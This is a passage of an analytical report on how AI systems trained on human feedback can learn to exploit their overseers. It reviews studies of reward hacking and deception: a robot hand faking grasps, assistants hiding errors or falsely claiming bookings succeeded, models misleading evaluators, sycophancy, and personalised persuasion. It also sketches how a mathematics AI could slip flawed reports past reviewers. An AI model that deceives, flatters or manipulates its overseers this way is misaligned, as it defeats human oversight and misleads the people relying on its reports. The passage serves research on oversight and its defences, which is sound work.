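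We can predict from the inequality that auditors will lie, but not what numbers they will write down. Duflo and colleagues explain the clustering below the limit by assuming that auditors wanted the factories to pass without attracting attention. Inventing a reading just below the limit was also cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one. A system that knew the legal limit and the auditor's incentives might have guessed this pattern, but it could not have derived the limit.

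A company that employs its own safety reviewers and is eager to release a product could create a similar conflict of interest. Reviewers who expect to suffer for rejecting a system may approve a flawed one, even if the system doesn't know how they are paid. This incentive raises a flawed system's baseline chance of approval, and keeping the system ignorant would not lower it. Independent pay, random assignment and surprise checks address the problem more directly, although auditors in the reformed group still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

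### Images that mislead networks and people

Some blind spots come from the way people see and can't be predicted from time limits or pay. A system might still find them by studying the errors of other machines. Image-recognition networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, images with small changes calculated to make a network give the wrong answer. A change designed for one network often fools others that the designer never examined.

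In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether such changes also affect people. They altered photographs to mislead ten networks at once, some of which had an added layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does. They then showed the photographs to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

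When a photograph showed neither animal, more than half of people's answers matched the animal that the change favoured. When it showed one of them, people made more mistakes than with a control image, to which the researchers had added the same pattern upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports 4 to 9 percentage points more errors, in what was probably the same experiment, since it had the same numbers of participants. The changes generally did not fool people who had unlimited time to look.

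Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller changes without a time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture, for example of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. When no colour value moved by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, the smallest change tested, people chose the version favoured by the networks 52% of the time, compared with 85% for another network. The study had 389 participants, enough to be confident that the effect was real, but a prediction that is right 52% of the time gives only about 0.001 bits of information about each choice. The predictions of Hagelbarger's penny-matching machine gave about three times as much.

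Images altered using networks that resist adversarial examples can have much larger effects on people. Developers include altered images in these networks' training so that the networks learn to classify such images correctly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to alter photographs of animals, then showed people each photograph for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories. With the largest changes in the range they focused on, about 90% of answers did not match the original animal. When the researchers tried to make people see a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing times, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

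Gaziv and colleagues used no data from human subjects to make these changes. If the base success rate is 11%, the networks must still have supplied at least log₂(60/11), or about 2.4 bits, of information about how people would see each picture. But these people may not have been mistaken. The researchers counted any answer that differed from the original category as an error, and a change large enough to make a dog look like a cat may have added some real cat features.

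The networks had also learned a fair amount about people from ImageNet, more than a million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. Each label can carry up to about ten bits, so the labels alone could hold more than ten million bits, about as much information as an English speaker knows about the language. Most of this information is about animals and objects, but it also reflects where people draw the lines between categories.

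Removing the labels would still leave some traces of people. Lao (2026), in *Position*, points out that the photographer has usually centered the object, and that someone then chose the picture for the collection. In an image search for cups, many handles pointed to the right. The diagrams in an engineering textbook could also reveal something about people, because people drew them for others to look at. But Lao also notes that a system can learn some visual regularities from geometry and motion, which don't depend on human choices.

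Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks respond to the same changes because both are sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Two quite different network designs influenced people in the predicted direction, so the effect doesn't seem to require a close copy of the human visual system. If this explanation is right, a system trained on unlabelled pictures of the natural world might acquire some of this sensitivity. The experiments didn't test that, because all the networks had learned from human labels.

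The overlap between networks and people is also limited. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that their agreement on adversarial images was weak and depended heavily on the choice of images and answer options. People often seemed to guess from superficial features such as colour, and agreement fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for this.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for disagreements instead. They generated 1,008 images that pairs of adversarially trained networks put into different categories, and asked 60 people to choose between the two categories. Each of the four networks predicted people's choices on its own images 49% to 51% of the time, while the majority choice of other people predicted them 85% to 87% of the time.

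The design of the test guaranteed the 50% average across the four networks, because the two networks in a pair always disagreed and every human answer therefore matched exactly one of them. The result does show that none of the four was noticeably closer to human judgement than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other networks that played no part in making the images. These agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. A network can therefore be a useful but unreliable guide to what people will see.

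A mathematics AI might similarly find that other proof-checking programs miss certain errors, and guess that people miss them too. The image experiments make this conceivable, but they don't show that it would work. Reading a proof takes much longer than glancing at a photograph, and the reader can go back over a doubtful step. The effect in the image experiments was also very small when the changes were slight and people had time to look.

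### What a system could not work out

Each of these predictions depended on facts that general principles could not supply. To predict the auditors' reports, someone had to know that factories chose their own auditors and that the dust limit was 150. Gujarat also limited each audit team to 15 factories a year and barred audit firms from working for the same factory more than three years in a row. Another state could have set different limits.

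Language is arbitrary in the same way. A system could reason that reviewers need some word for a flaw but be unable to work out what the word is. As in Diplomacy, teams of reviewers can settle on different conventions, such as which section they read first or how much explanation they expect for a routine step. Some of these conventions make sense as ways to save time, but others may survive only because a former manager preferred them.

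General principles also describe a typical overseer, not the person who will read a particular report. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study had between five and 30 years of experience, and some found cancers in the laboratory that others missed. No one could have used the theory of thresholds to predict which radiologist would overlook which cancer.

However, many of these facts take little information to specify. For example, specifying which of 14 equally likely radiologists will read a scan takes only 3.8 bits. A system that can't derive such facts could still find them in a staff list or infer some of them from how people respond to its work.

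## Learning what overseers approve of from their own feedback

Many AI systems learn from how people respond to their work. Developers use people's approvals, ratings and comparisons, known as the feedback signal, to train a system or choose between versions of it. They want the system to learn from this signal what good work is, but every response also carries some information about the person who gave it. A system that began with no knowledge of people could therefore learn what they approve of, including things they shouldn't approve of.

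### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that a system may need little feedback. They wanted simulated robots to learn tasks that are easy to recognise but hard to define, such as a backflip. One neural network controlled the robot, and another, the reward model, learned to predict which behaviour a person would prefer.

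The robot starts by moving at random. A person watches two clips of its movements, each one or two seconds long, and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. The reward model gives each clip a total score, R₁ or R₂, and predicts the person's choice from the difference:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two clips have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that the person will choose the first. If the first clip scores two points more, the predicted chance is 88%. The training program adjusts the reward model to match the person's choices, while the robot's controller learns by trial and error to earn higher scores. The robot's new movements provide new clips for the person to compare.

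The robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), counts this as about 900 bits. The limit is higher, because the person could also call two clips equally good, and an answer with three options can carry up to 1.58 bits. But people make mistakes, and the method assumes that 10% of their answers are random. About 5% of two-way choices would then be wrong, so each choice would carry at most 0.71 bits, for a total of about 640 bits.

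These bits had to include both everything the robot learned about what a backflip is and anything they revealed about the person judging it. The reward model could not separate the two because it was trained only to predict which clip the person would choose.

### The robot hand

In another task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI reports that the hand instead learned to block the camera's view of the object, which made it look as if the hand had grasped it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

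OpenAI doesn't describe how this behaviour developed, but the training method suggests a likely sequence. At first the hand moves at random, and in a few clips it passes in front of the object. On a flat screen, these clips look more like a grasp than the others do, so the evaluator prefers them. The reward model learns to give those positions high scores, and the controller learns to move the hand there more often. Once all the clips look roughly like a grasp, the evaluator picks the most convincing ones, and the imitation improves.

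The controller only needs to learn which hand positions score well. It needs no concept of a camera or a viewer, even though its final behaviour depends on the camera's position and the evaluator's difficulty judging depth. The evaluator's mistakes lead the reward model to give certain hand positions high scores.

A real grasp would have looked just as good, but the hand was probably less likely to make one by chance. Suppose one random movement in 1,000 only looks like a grasp from the camera's position, and one in a million is a real grasp. In 10,000 movements, the hand will produce about ten false grasps and have a 1% chance of producing a real one. Training would therefore reinforce the false grasp first. If the two look identical to the evaluator, later feedback will not favor switching to the real one.

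Training also makes it easy for the robot to use trial and error in place of knowledge about people, because an evaluator who sees an unconvincing grasp just picks the other clip rather than shutting the robot down.

The robot hand is a single example, the researchers noticed the trick, and OpenAI gives no figures for how often such tricks occurred. But the example shows that a system can come to exploit a weakness in its evaluators without first learning anything about people.

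### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a general theory of feedback from people who can't see everything. In one example, an AI assistant installs software while the user sees only a log. If the installation fails, the assistant can show the error message or hide it. It can also skip the installation. When the log is empty, the user can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

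Suppose a working installation is worth 10 points to the user, a skipped one 0, a failure with an error message −5, and a hidden failure −8 because it takes longer to find. Half of all installations fail. A user who sees an empty log thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, so the user values the empty log at 0.25 × (−8) = −2.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as the user sees it |
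|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1 | 4 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −2 |

Training on this user's feedback will favour hiding errors. It would favour showing them only if the user suspected that more than 62.5% of empty logs concealed a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", where the assistant looks better because the user overestimates its work more. The opposite problem is "overjustification", in which the assistant spends too much effort proving that it did well. For example, if users assume an empty log means the assistant did nothing, the assistant may learn to produce long logs they would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole hour-long meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

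They proved that if the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best, training on appearances leads to at least one of these problems. Let J be the true average value of a behaviour, J_obs its average value as the evaluator sees it, E⁺ the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

The behaviour that looks best has a higher J_obs than the truly best behaviour but a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This means overseers overestimate it more (higher E⁺) or underestimate it less (lower E⁻). In the software example, hiding errors raises E⁺ from 0 to 3.

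This argument doesn't depend on what the AI knows, so it applies even to an AI that knows nothing about people. But it assumes unlimited feedback and training that finds the behaviour that looks best, and a system with a few hundred ratings might fall well short of finding it. It also assumes that the evaluator doesn't know how the AI tends to behave. A user who knew exactly when this assistant hides errors, and reasoned perfectly, wouldn't be misled by the empty log.

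Developers can reduce the problem by accounting for what the evaluator saw and believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases with simulated users, where standard training had always failed. This method found the best behaviour in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. In the software example, even unlimited feedback isn't enough to determine how the user values some of the outcomes.

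This solution would be awkward for the designers of a domain-restricted AI because it requires a model of what the evaluator believes, and they are trying to keep models of people out of the system.

### Training language models on approval

There is more evidence about language models, but they know a great deal about people before they receive any feedback. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training that produced the backflip, makes models better at convincing people of wrong answers.

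One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators didn't know whether a model had produced the work before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong work approved |
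|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. In the first case, evaluators made more mistakes than they would have made by tossing a coin.

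The ratings contained little information compared with what the models already knew. The researchers used 8,525 ratings in the first case and 38,716 comparisons in the second. At about one bit per comparison, even the larger set contains about 0.3% as much information as an English speaker knows about the language. None of the increases doubled the share of wrong work that people approved, so under the limit on the chance of success, less than one useful bit per answer could explain them.

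Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model, without using human ratings, whenever its program passed the two simplest tests in a standard set. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests. After this training, some of the model's wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on tests. A reward based on one simple fact about evaluators was enough to make the model's mistakes harder for them to catch.

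### A dispute over the evidence

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the question-answering experiment. The reward model wasn't given the passage that a question was about, so it couldn't check whether an answer was right. The model answering the questions was given only the beginning of the passage, which didn't contain enough information to find the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases.

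The researchers repeated the training that used general preferences, this time with a newer language model, full passages for both models and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repeat the human study or the other two cases. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, and that the model's programs had a strict length limit, which may have encouraged dense code.

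The missing text doesn't fully explain the original effect. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again while keeping their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, which suggests that the effect was fragile.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They defend the missing passage as realistic because people in a hurry can't check every answer against a long document either. They also say that popular training software commonly cuts texts short.

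The dispute helps show when feedback teaches a model to mislead. In the original experiment, the reward model could judge only how an argument sounded, so the model being trained could do better only by sounding more convincing. When the passage was available, giving the right answer became a good way to earn a reward. An overseer who can't check the technical reports they approve would be in the same position as the original reward model.

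### Treating a vulnerable minority differently

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that feedback can encourage models to mislead people. One of them, Micah Carroll, had helped to show it in an earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). That study trained models on approval from users, played by other language models, instead of paid raters. The trained model had already been through safety training and behaved well in most cases at the start.

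In one setting, the model tried to book something for a user, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from booking at all.

In another setting, users described a harmful habit to a model acting as a therapist. Most of them gave good ratings to sensible advice, but 2% gave good ratings when the model encouraged the habit. The model learned to encourage these users while still advising the others properly. It could tell the two groups apart by descriptions of the users' characters, which implied that the 2% were gullible or overdependent on the therapist. The model learned the same behaviour when the descriptions didn't imply this, as long as the two groups differed in some other way.

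If 2% of users are vulnerable, telling them apart from the rest takes an average of only 0.14 bits of information per user. But the model also had to learn which response each group rewards, and it started with extensive knowledge of human character. These results depend on ratings from simulated users, which may not match those of real people.

The attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice. When another AI system filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking model stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect any change, especially when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

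Williams and colleagues think paid raters are harder to exploit than users because a model usually knows nothing about the particular rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. A company could give its overseers similar protection by hiding from the model who will review each report, though this wouldn't help with weaknesses they all share.

### Flattery in a real product

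OpenAI began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 28, 2025, three days after finishing its release. The company withdrew the update because it made the model too sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered users and agreed with them excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

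The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its account doesn't show how much of the problem the ratings caused.

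OpenAI had also relied on users' approval to decide whether to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy. But OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Because users' approval had also helped to train the model, it wasn't an independent check for a fault that users tend to like. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the measurements look good.

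Users seem to be poor at noticing sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict. Participants also rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality. Stanford University (2026) reports that they called sycophantic and other models objective equally often. If so, asking users whether a model is objective would reveal almost nothing about whether it is flattering them.

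Training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this amplification mathematically. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises one such mechanism, in which training strengthens the tendency to agree with the user if agreeing already tends to earn a higher reward.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and raters approve 60% of these but only 50% of the others. Knowing whether an answer agrees then gives only about 0.007 bits of information about whether a rater will approve it. But if developers repeatedly train the model to copy its approved answers, each round multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.2. After ten rounds, 86% of its answers will agree with the user, even if the training process uses no concept of flattery.

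However, feedback may not be the main source of sycophancy in current models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three open models through their training and measured sycophancy in three ways. Most of the sycophancy was present before training on human preferences began. This training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and measure, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

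This finding supports restricting what an AI reads, since a system trained only on mathematics would miss much of the text from which ordinary models seem to learn sycophancy. But feedback could still make the system more sycophantic, and any such effect is harder to avoid if people rate its work.

Developers have several ways to reduce sycophancy. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the reward into separate parts so that training could distinguish giving in to pressure from ignoring evidence, which reduced one kind of sycophancy by up to 17 points. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, had models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, which brought sycophancy close to zero. Telling models not to be sycophantic helped less and sometimes backfired. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that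 such methods can make models worse at revising their answers when they should.

All these methods target a bias that researchers already know about. They would do little about a blind spot nobody has noticed, such as a kind of mathematical error that reviewers regularly miss.

### Better-informed evaluators and automatic checks

Another response is to improve the feedback so that evaluators can tell good work from bad. A system would then gain nothing by making bad work look good. OpenAI's white lines helped evaluators judge the robot hand in this way. Wen and colleagues also trained versions of their models on whether each answer was actually correct, or whether each program passed every test in the standard set, an average of 34 per problem. These models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled evaluators far less often.

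Evaluators may decide better with less information if having all the details leads them to make more mistakes, as *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) showed. Even an AI that shared such an evaluator's goals could then have a reason to withhold information. An overseer would find it hard to tell this AI from one that hides information for bad reasons.

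Mathematics offers a stronger option, the proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A human reviewer's habits don't affect its verdicts. A system could submit a million proofs to a sound checker without learning which errors people miss, because an invalid proof would never earn a reward.

The check has to be thorough as well as automatic. Wen and colleagues' two simple tests were automatic, but they missed the same kinds of errors as the evaluators they imitated. A proof checker can't establish whether the theorem it verified is the one people wanted. Someone has to judge that, and probably also whether the explanation is clear and the result useful. If developers train the system on these judgements, it will again receive information about the people who make them.

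A system can end up with information about its reviewers even if its training uses no human judgement. Suppose developers train 1,000 versions of a system using only a proof checker, then keep the version whose explanations reviewers like best. That choice can supply up to log₂(1,000), or about 10, bits of information about the reviewers, which is enough in principle to identify one weakness out of a thousand. The developers could use one group of people to choose the system and another to oversee it, but this protects only against weaknesses that the two groups don't share. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the final evaluators weren't the people whose ratings were used for training, but they still approved more wrong answers after the training.

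## Persuasion experiments: what knowing the individual adds

Feedback from a group of raters mostly teaches a system about people in general. Facts about a particular overseer might help it further. Researchers have tested this by having language models argue with people, with and without information about them.

Such facts can help more when different people respond to different arguments. Suppose half of a company's reviewers are engineers and half are managers, and an AI has three arguments for approving a report. The table shows how many points each argument would add to a reviewer's support, measured on a 100-point scale.

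| Argument | Engineers | Managers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An AI that knew nothing about people would have to pick an argument at random, and would gain 6.3 points on average. If it knew how well each argument works in general, it would always use A and gain 9. If it also knew each reviewer's job, which takes one bit, it could use A on engineers and B on managers and gain 11. Learning more about the reviewers wouldn't help, because 11 is the most these arguments can achieve.

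More generally, let q(x) be the share of people who are of type x, and s(a, x) the effect of argument a on them. Knowing each person's type then adds

gain = Σ_x q(x) max_a s(a, x) − max_a Σ_x q(x) s(a, x)

The first term is the most a persuader can achieve with the available arguments, given any amount of knowledge about people. The second is what a persuader can achieve with general knowledge alone. If the same argument works best on everyone, the two terms are equal, and facts about the individual don't help the persuader, however many bits they contain.

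### Six facts about an opponent

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on 600 ten-minute online debates with 900 people on topics such as school uniforms. The researchers told each participant which side to argue, regardless of what the participant believed. The opponent, either GPT-4 or another person, argued the other side. In half of the debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing.

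Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table compares the odds that they ended up agreeing more with their opponent (the chance that this happened divided by the chance that it didn't). The baseline is a human opponent who didn't have the six facts.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
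| GPT-4 without the facts | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with the facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% increase is statistically significant, but it combines the effect of the facts with GPT-4's general skill at arguing. Comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them isolates their effect. The original article reported that this difference was significant too, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so they may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the odds.

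The researchers didn't calculate how much information the six facts contain, but the answer options give an upper limit. An earlier version of the paper, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, lists three options for gender, four for political affiliation, and six for each of the other four facts. That gives 3 × 4 × 6⁴ = 15,552 possible combinations, or at most 13.9 bits. The true figure is lower because some answers are more common than others and some predict each other. For example, most retired people are in the older age groups.

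In principle, 13.9 bits could multiply a small chance of success by 15,552. The estimated effect was far smaller, a 48.7% increase in the odds. That multiplies the chance by at most 1.487, so log₂(1.487), or about 0.57 bits of useful information, could account for it. The other bits may have been irrelevant to the debates, or GPT-4 may have been unable to use them. Its language changed little when it had the personal facts, at least on broad measures such as emotional tone and analytical style.

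Facts about people could also help a system choose whom to approach. In the earlier version, with 820 participants, Republicans had 60% higher odds than Democrats of moving towards their opponent's position. But this was the only significant result among 25 demographic comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result.

### A larger study with a smaller effect

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after talking for about nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them of it. On average, these conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

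The researchers tried three ways of tailoring the conversation to the individual. The first gave the model the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. The second used this information and nine demographic and political facts to train the model, and the third used the same data to train a separate model that chose among its replies. Overall, personalisation added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point in any experiment.

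The models had more information about individuals than GPT-4 had in the debates. A rating from 0 to 100 carries up to 6.7 bits, and a 100-character explanation would add about 100 bits, at one bit per character. Yet the gain from this information was only about 5% of the average effect, and several other changes made a bigger difference.

| Change | Added effect on opinions |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 points |
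| Ten times as much computing power for training | 1.59 points |
| Asking the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
| Choosing the most promising of 12 replies (open models) | 2.32 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, then used it to pick one of 12 replies. Each pick conveys at most log₂(12), or about 3.6, bits. Picking replies this way still raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, roughly matching one version of the much larger GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively.

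Other knowledge of psychology helped less. Prompts based on two established persuasion techniques, moral reframing and deep canvassing, worked worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Prompting the model to use facts and evidence worked best, and conversations with more factual claims generally changed people's minds more.

When models made more claims, they also made more false ones. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In these settings, the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The false claims may have been a by-product rather than a cause of the persuasion, because telling one model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive.

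### Why the two studies differ

The studies may not conflict. If opinions in the larger study had a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of 0.43 points would correspond to a roughly 3% increase in the odds. This is within the confidence interval Salvi and colleagues found for the six facts. Their study had only 150 debates for each kind of opponent, too few to measure a small effect.

Personal data may also have been more useful in the debates, because participants argued for an assigned side and their arguments revealed little about what they believed. In the larger study, people gave their own views, so a model without personal data could still infer things about them from their replies. Personal data therefore probably added less there.

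Another difference is that GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences in each stage of the debate. Choosing the right argument matters more when a system has room for only one than when it can try twenty. Neither study tested this explanation.

Other research on personalisation is also mixed. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes experiments by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles increased their willingness to pay or donate. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites a political experiment in which messages tailored to up to nine personal attributes did no better on average than a good generic message. The survey points out that personalisation can only add options, so it is more useful to ask which method gains most from them. This is true of a system that uses its information perfectly, but a real one can misjudge what a fact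 implies and choose a worse argument.

### Persuading people better than experts do

Language models could have another advantage if they understood people better than human persuaders do. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. Newer models have since proved more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than the AI did.

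The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI's methods and see what it would have said at each point in their own conversations, but this didn't significantly improve their results. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and speed. Without these limits, its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits.

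The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say, not from a better understanding of people. Across groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

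An AI could know little about its audience and still discover that long lists of claims are persuasive. If a reviewer tends to trust reports with more supporting arguments, a mathematics AI could exploit this by adding lemmas. However, the experiments concerned political opinions, and a reviewer of a proof may find extra lemmas annoying.

### From opinions to decisions

An overseer's decision matters more than their opinion, and two of the 2026 studies measured decisions involving money. In one experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence on average and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. The AI used the same strategy with everyone, explaining what a donation would achieve.

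In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as making participants prefer one of two investment funds. They told it either to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, or to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

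| Outcome | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the favoured fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched to the favoured health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |

The switching percentages include only people who initially preferred the other option. The last row shows how many people invested money in whichever strategy they had chosen, so it measures their willingness to act on their views more than whether they adopted the AI's.

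In the separate conversations about public policy, telling the AI to manipulate people raised the share of its messages containing a manipulative technique from 8.8% to 30.3%. The instruction significantly increased the number of people who changed their minds about health supplements, but not about policy or investments. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. The AI therefore needed more than a list of human weaknesses to exploit them reliably.

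Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. Identifying one of three countries takes at most 1.6 bits, so even this small amount of information could be useful to an AI. But people in one country may simply be easier to persuade, in which case knowing their country wouldn't help an AI choose a better argument.

### Small averages and single failures

These effects may well be smaller elsewhere. Researchers paid the participants to have long conversations, and most political messages get much less attention. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 randomised experiments on political advertisements and found small effects regardless of the context, message, sender or receiver. If every message has about the same small effect on everyone, even a perfect profile of each voter would add little. *On or off topic?* cites work by Kalla and Broockman, who found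 that campaign messages have very little influence on election results, and sometimes none.

An average can still hide differences between groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* describes a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect but influenced turnout in some subgroups.

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues more generally that people are not easy to fool. He says they compare what they hear with what they already believe, evaluate the arguments, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart. In his view, most attempts at mass persuasion fail, and those that succeed usually tell people something they were already inclined to accept.

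These defences may be weaker in technical oversight. A reviewer who knows little about a subject has few beliefs to check a claim against, and an AI with a long record of good work will seem competent. The AI also doesn't need to persuade most reviewers. Suppose persuasion raises the chance that a reviewer approves a flawed report from 1% to 2%, a small effect by the standards of these experiments. If the AI submits 50 flawed reports and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one is approved rises from 39% to 64%.

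Persuasion also doesn't have to last to influence an overseer's decision. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would be reassuring for an election months away, but an overseer who approves a system today may be unable to reverse the decision after the effect fades.

Companies can give overseers protections that the participants lacked. Akbulut and colleagues prevented people in the policy experiment from leaving the browser window, so they couldn't look anything up. An overseer can check claims and ask colleagues. If persuasion raises each reviewer's chance of approving a flawed report from 10% to 20%, requiring two independent approvals reduces the chance that it passes to 4%, compared with 1% without persuasion. The second approval helps less if both reviewers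 have the same blind spot.

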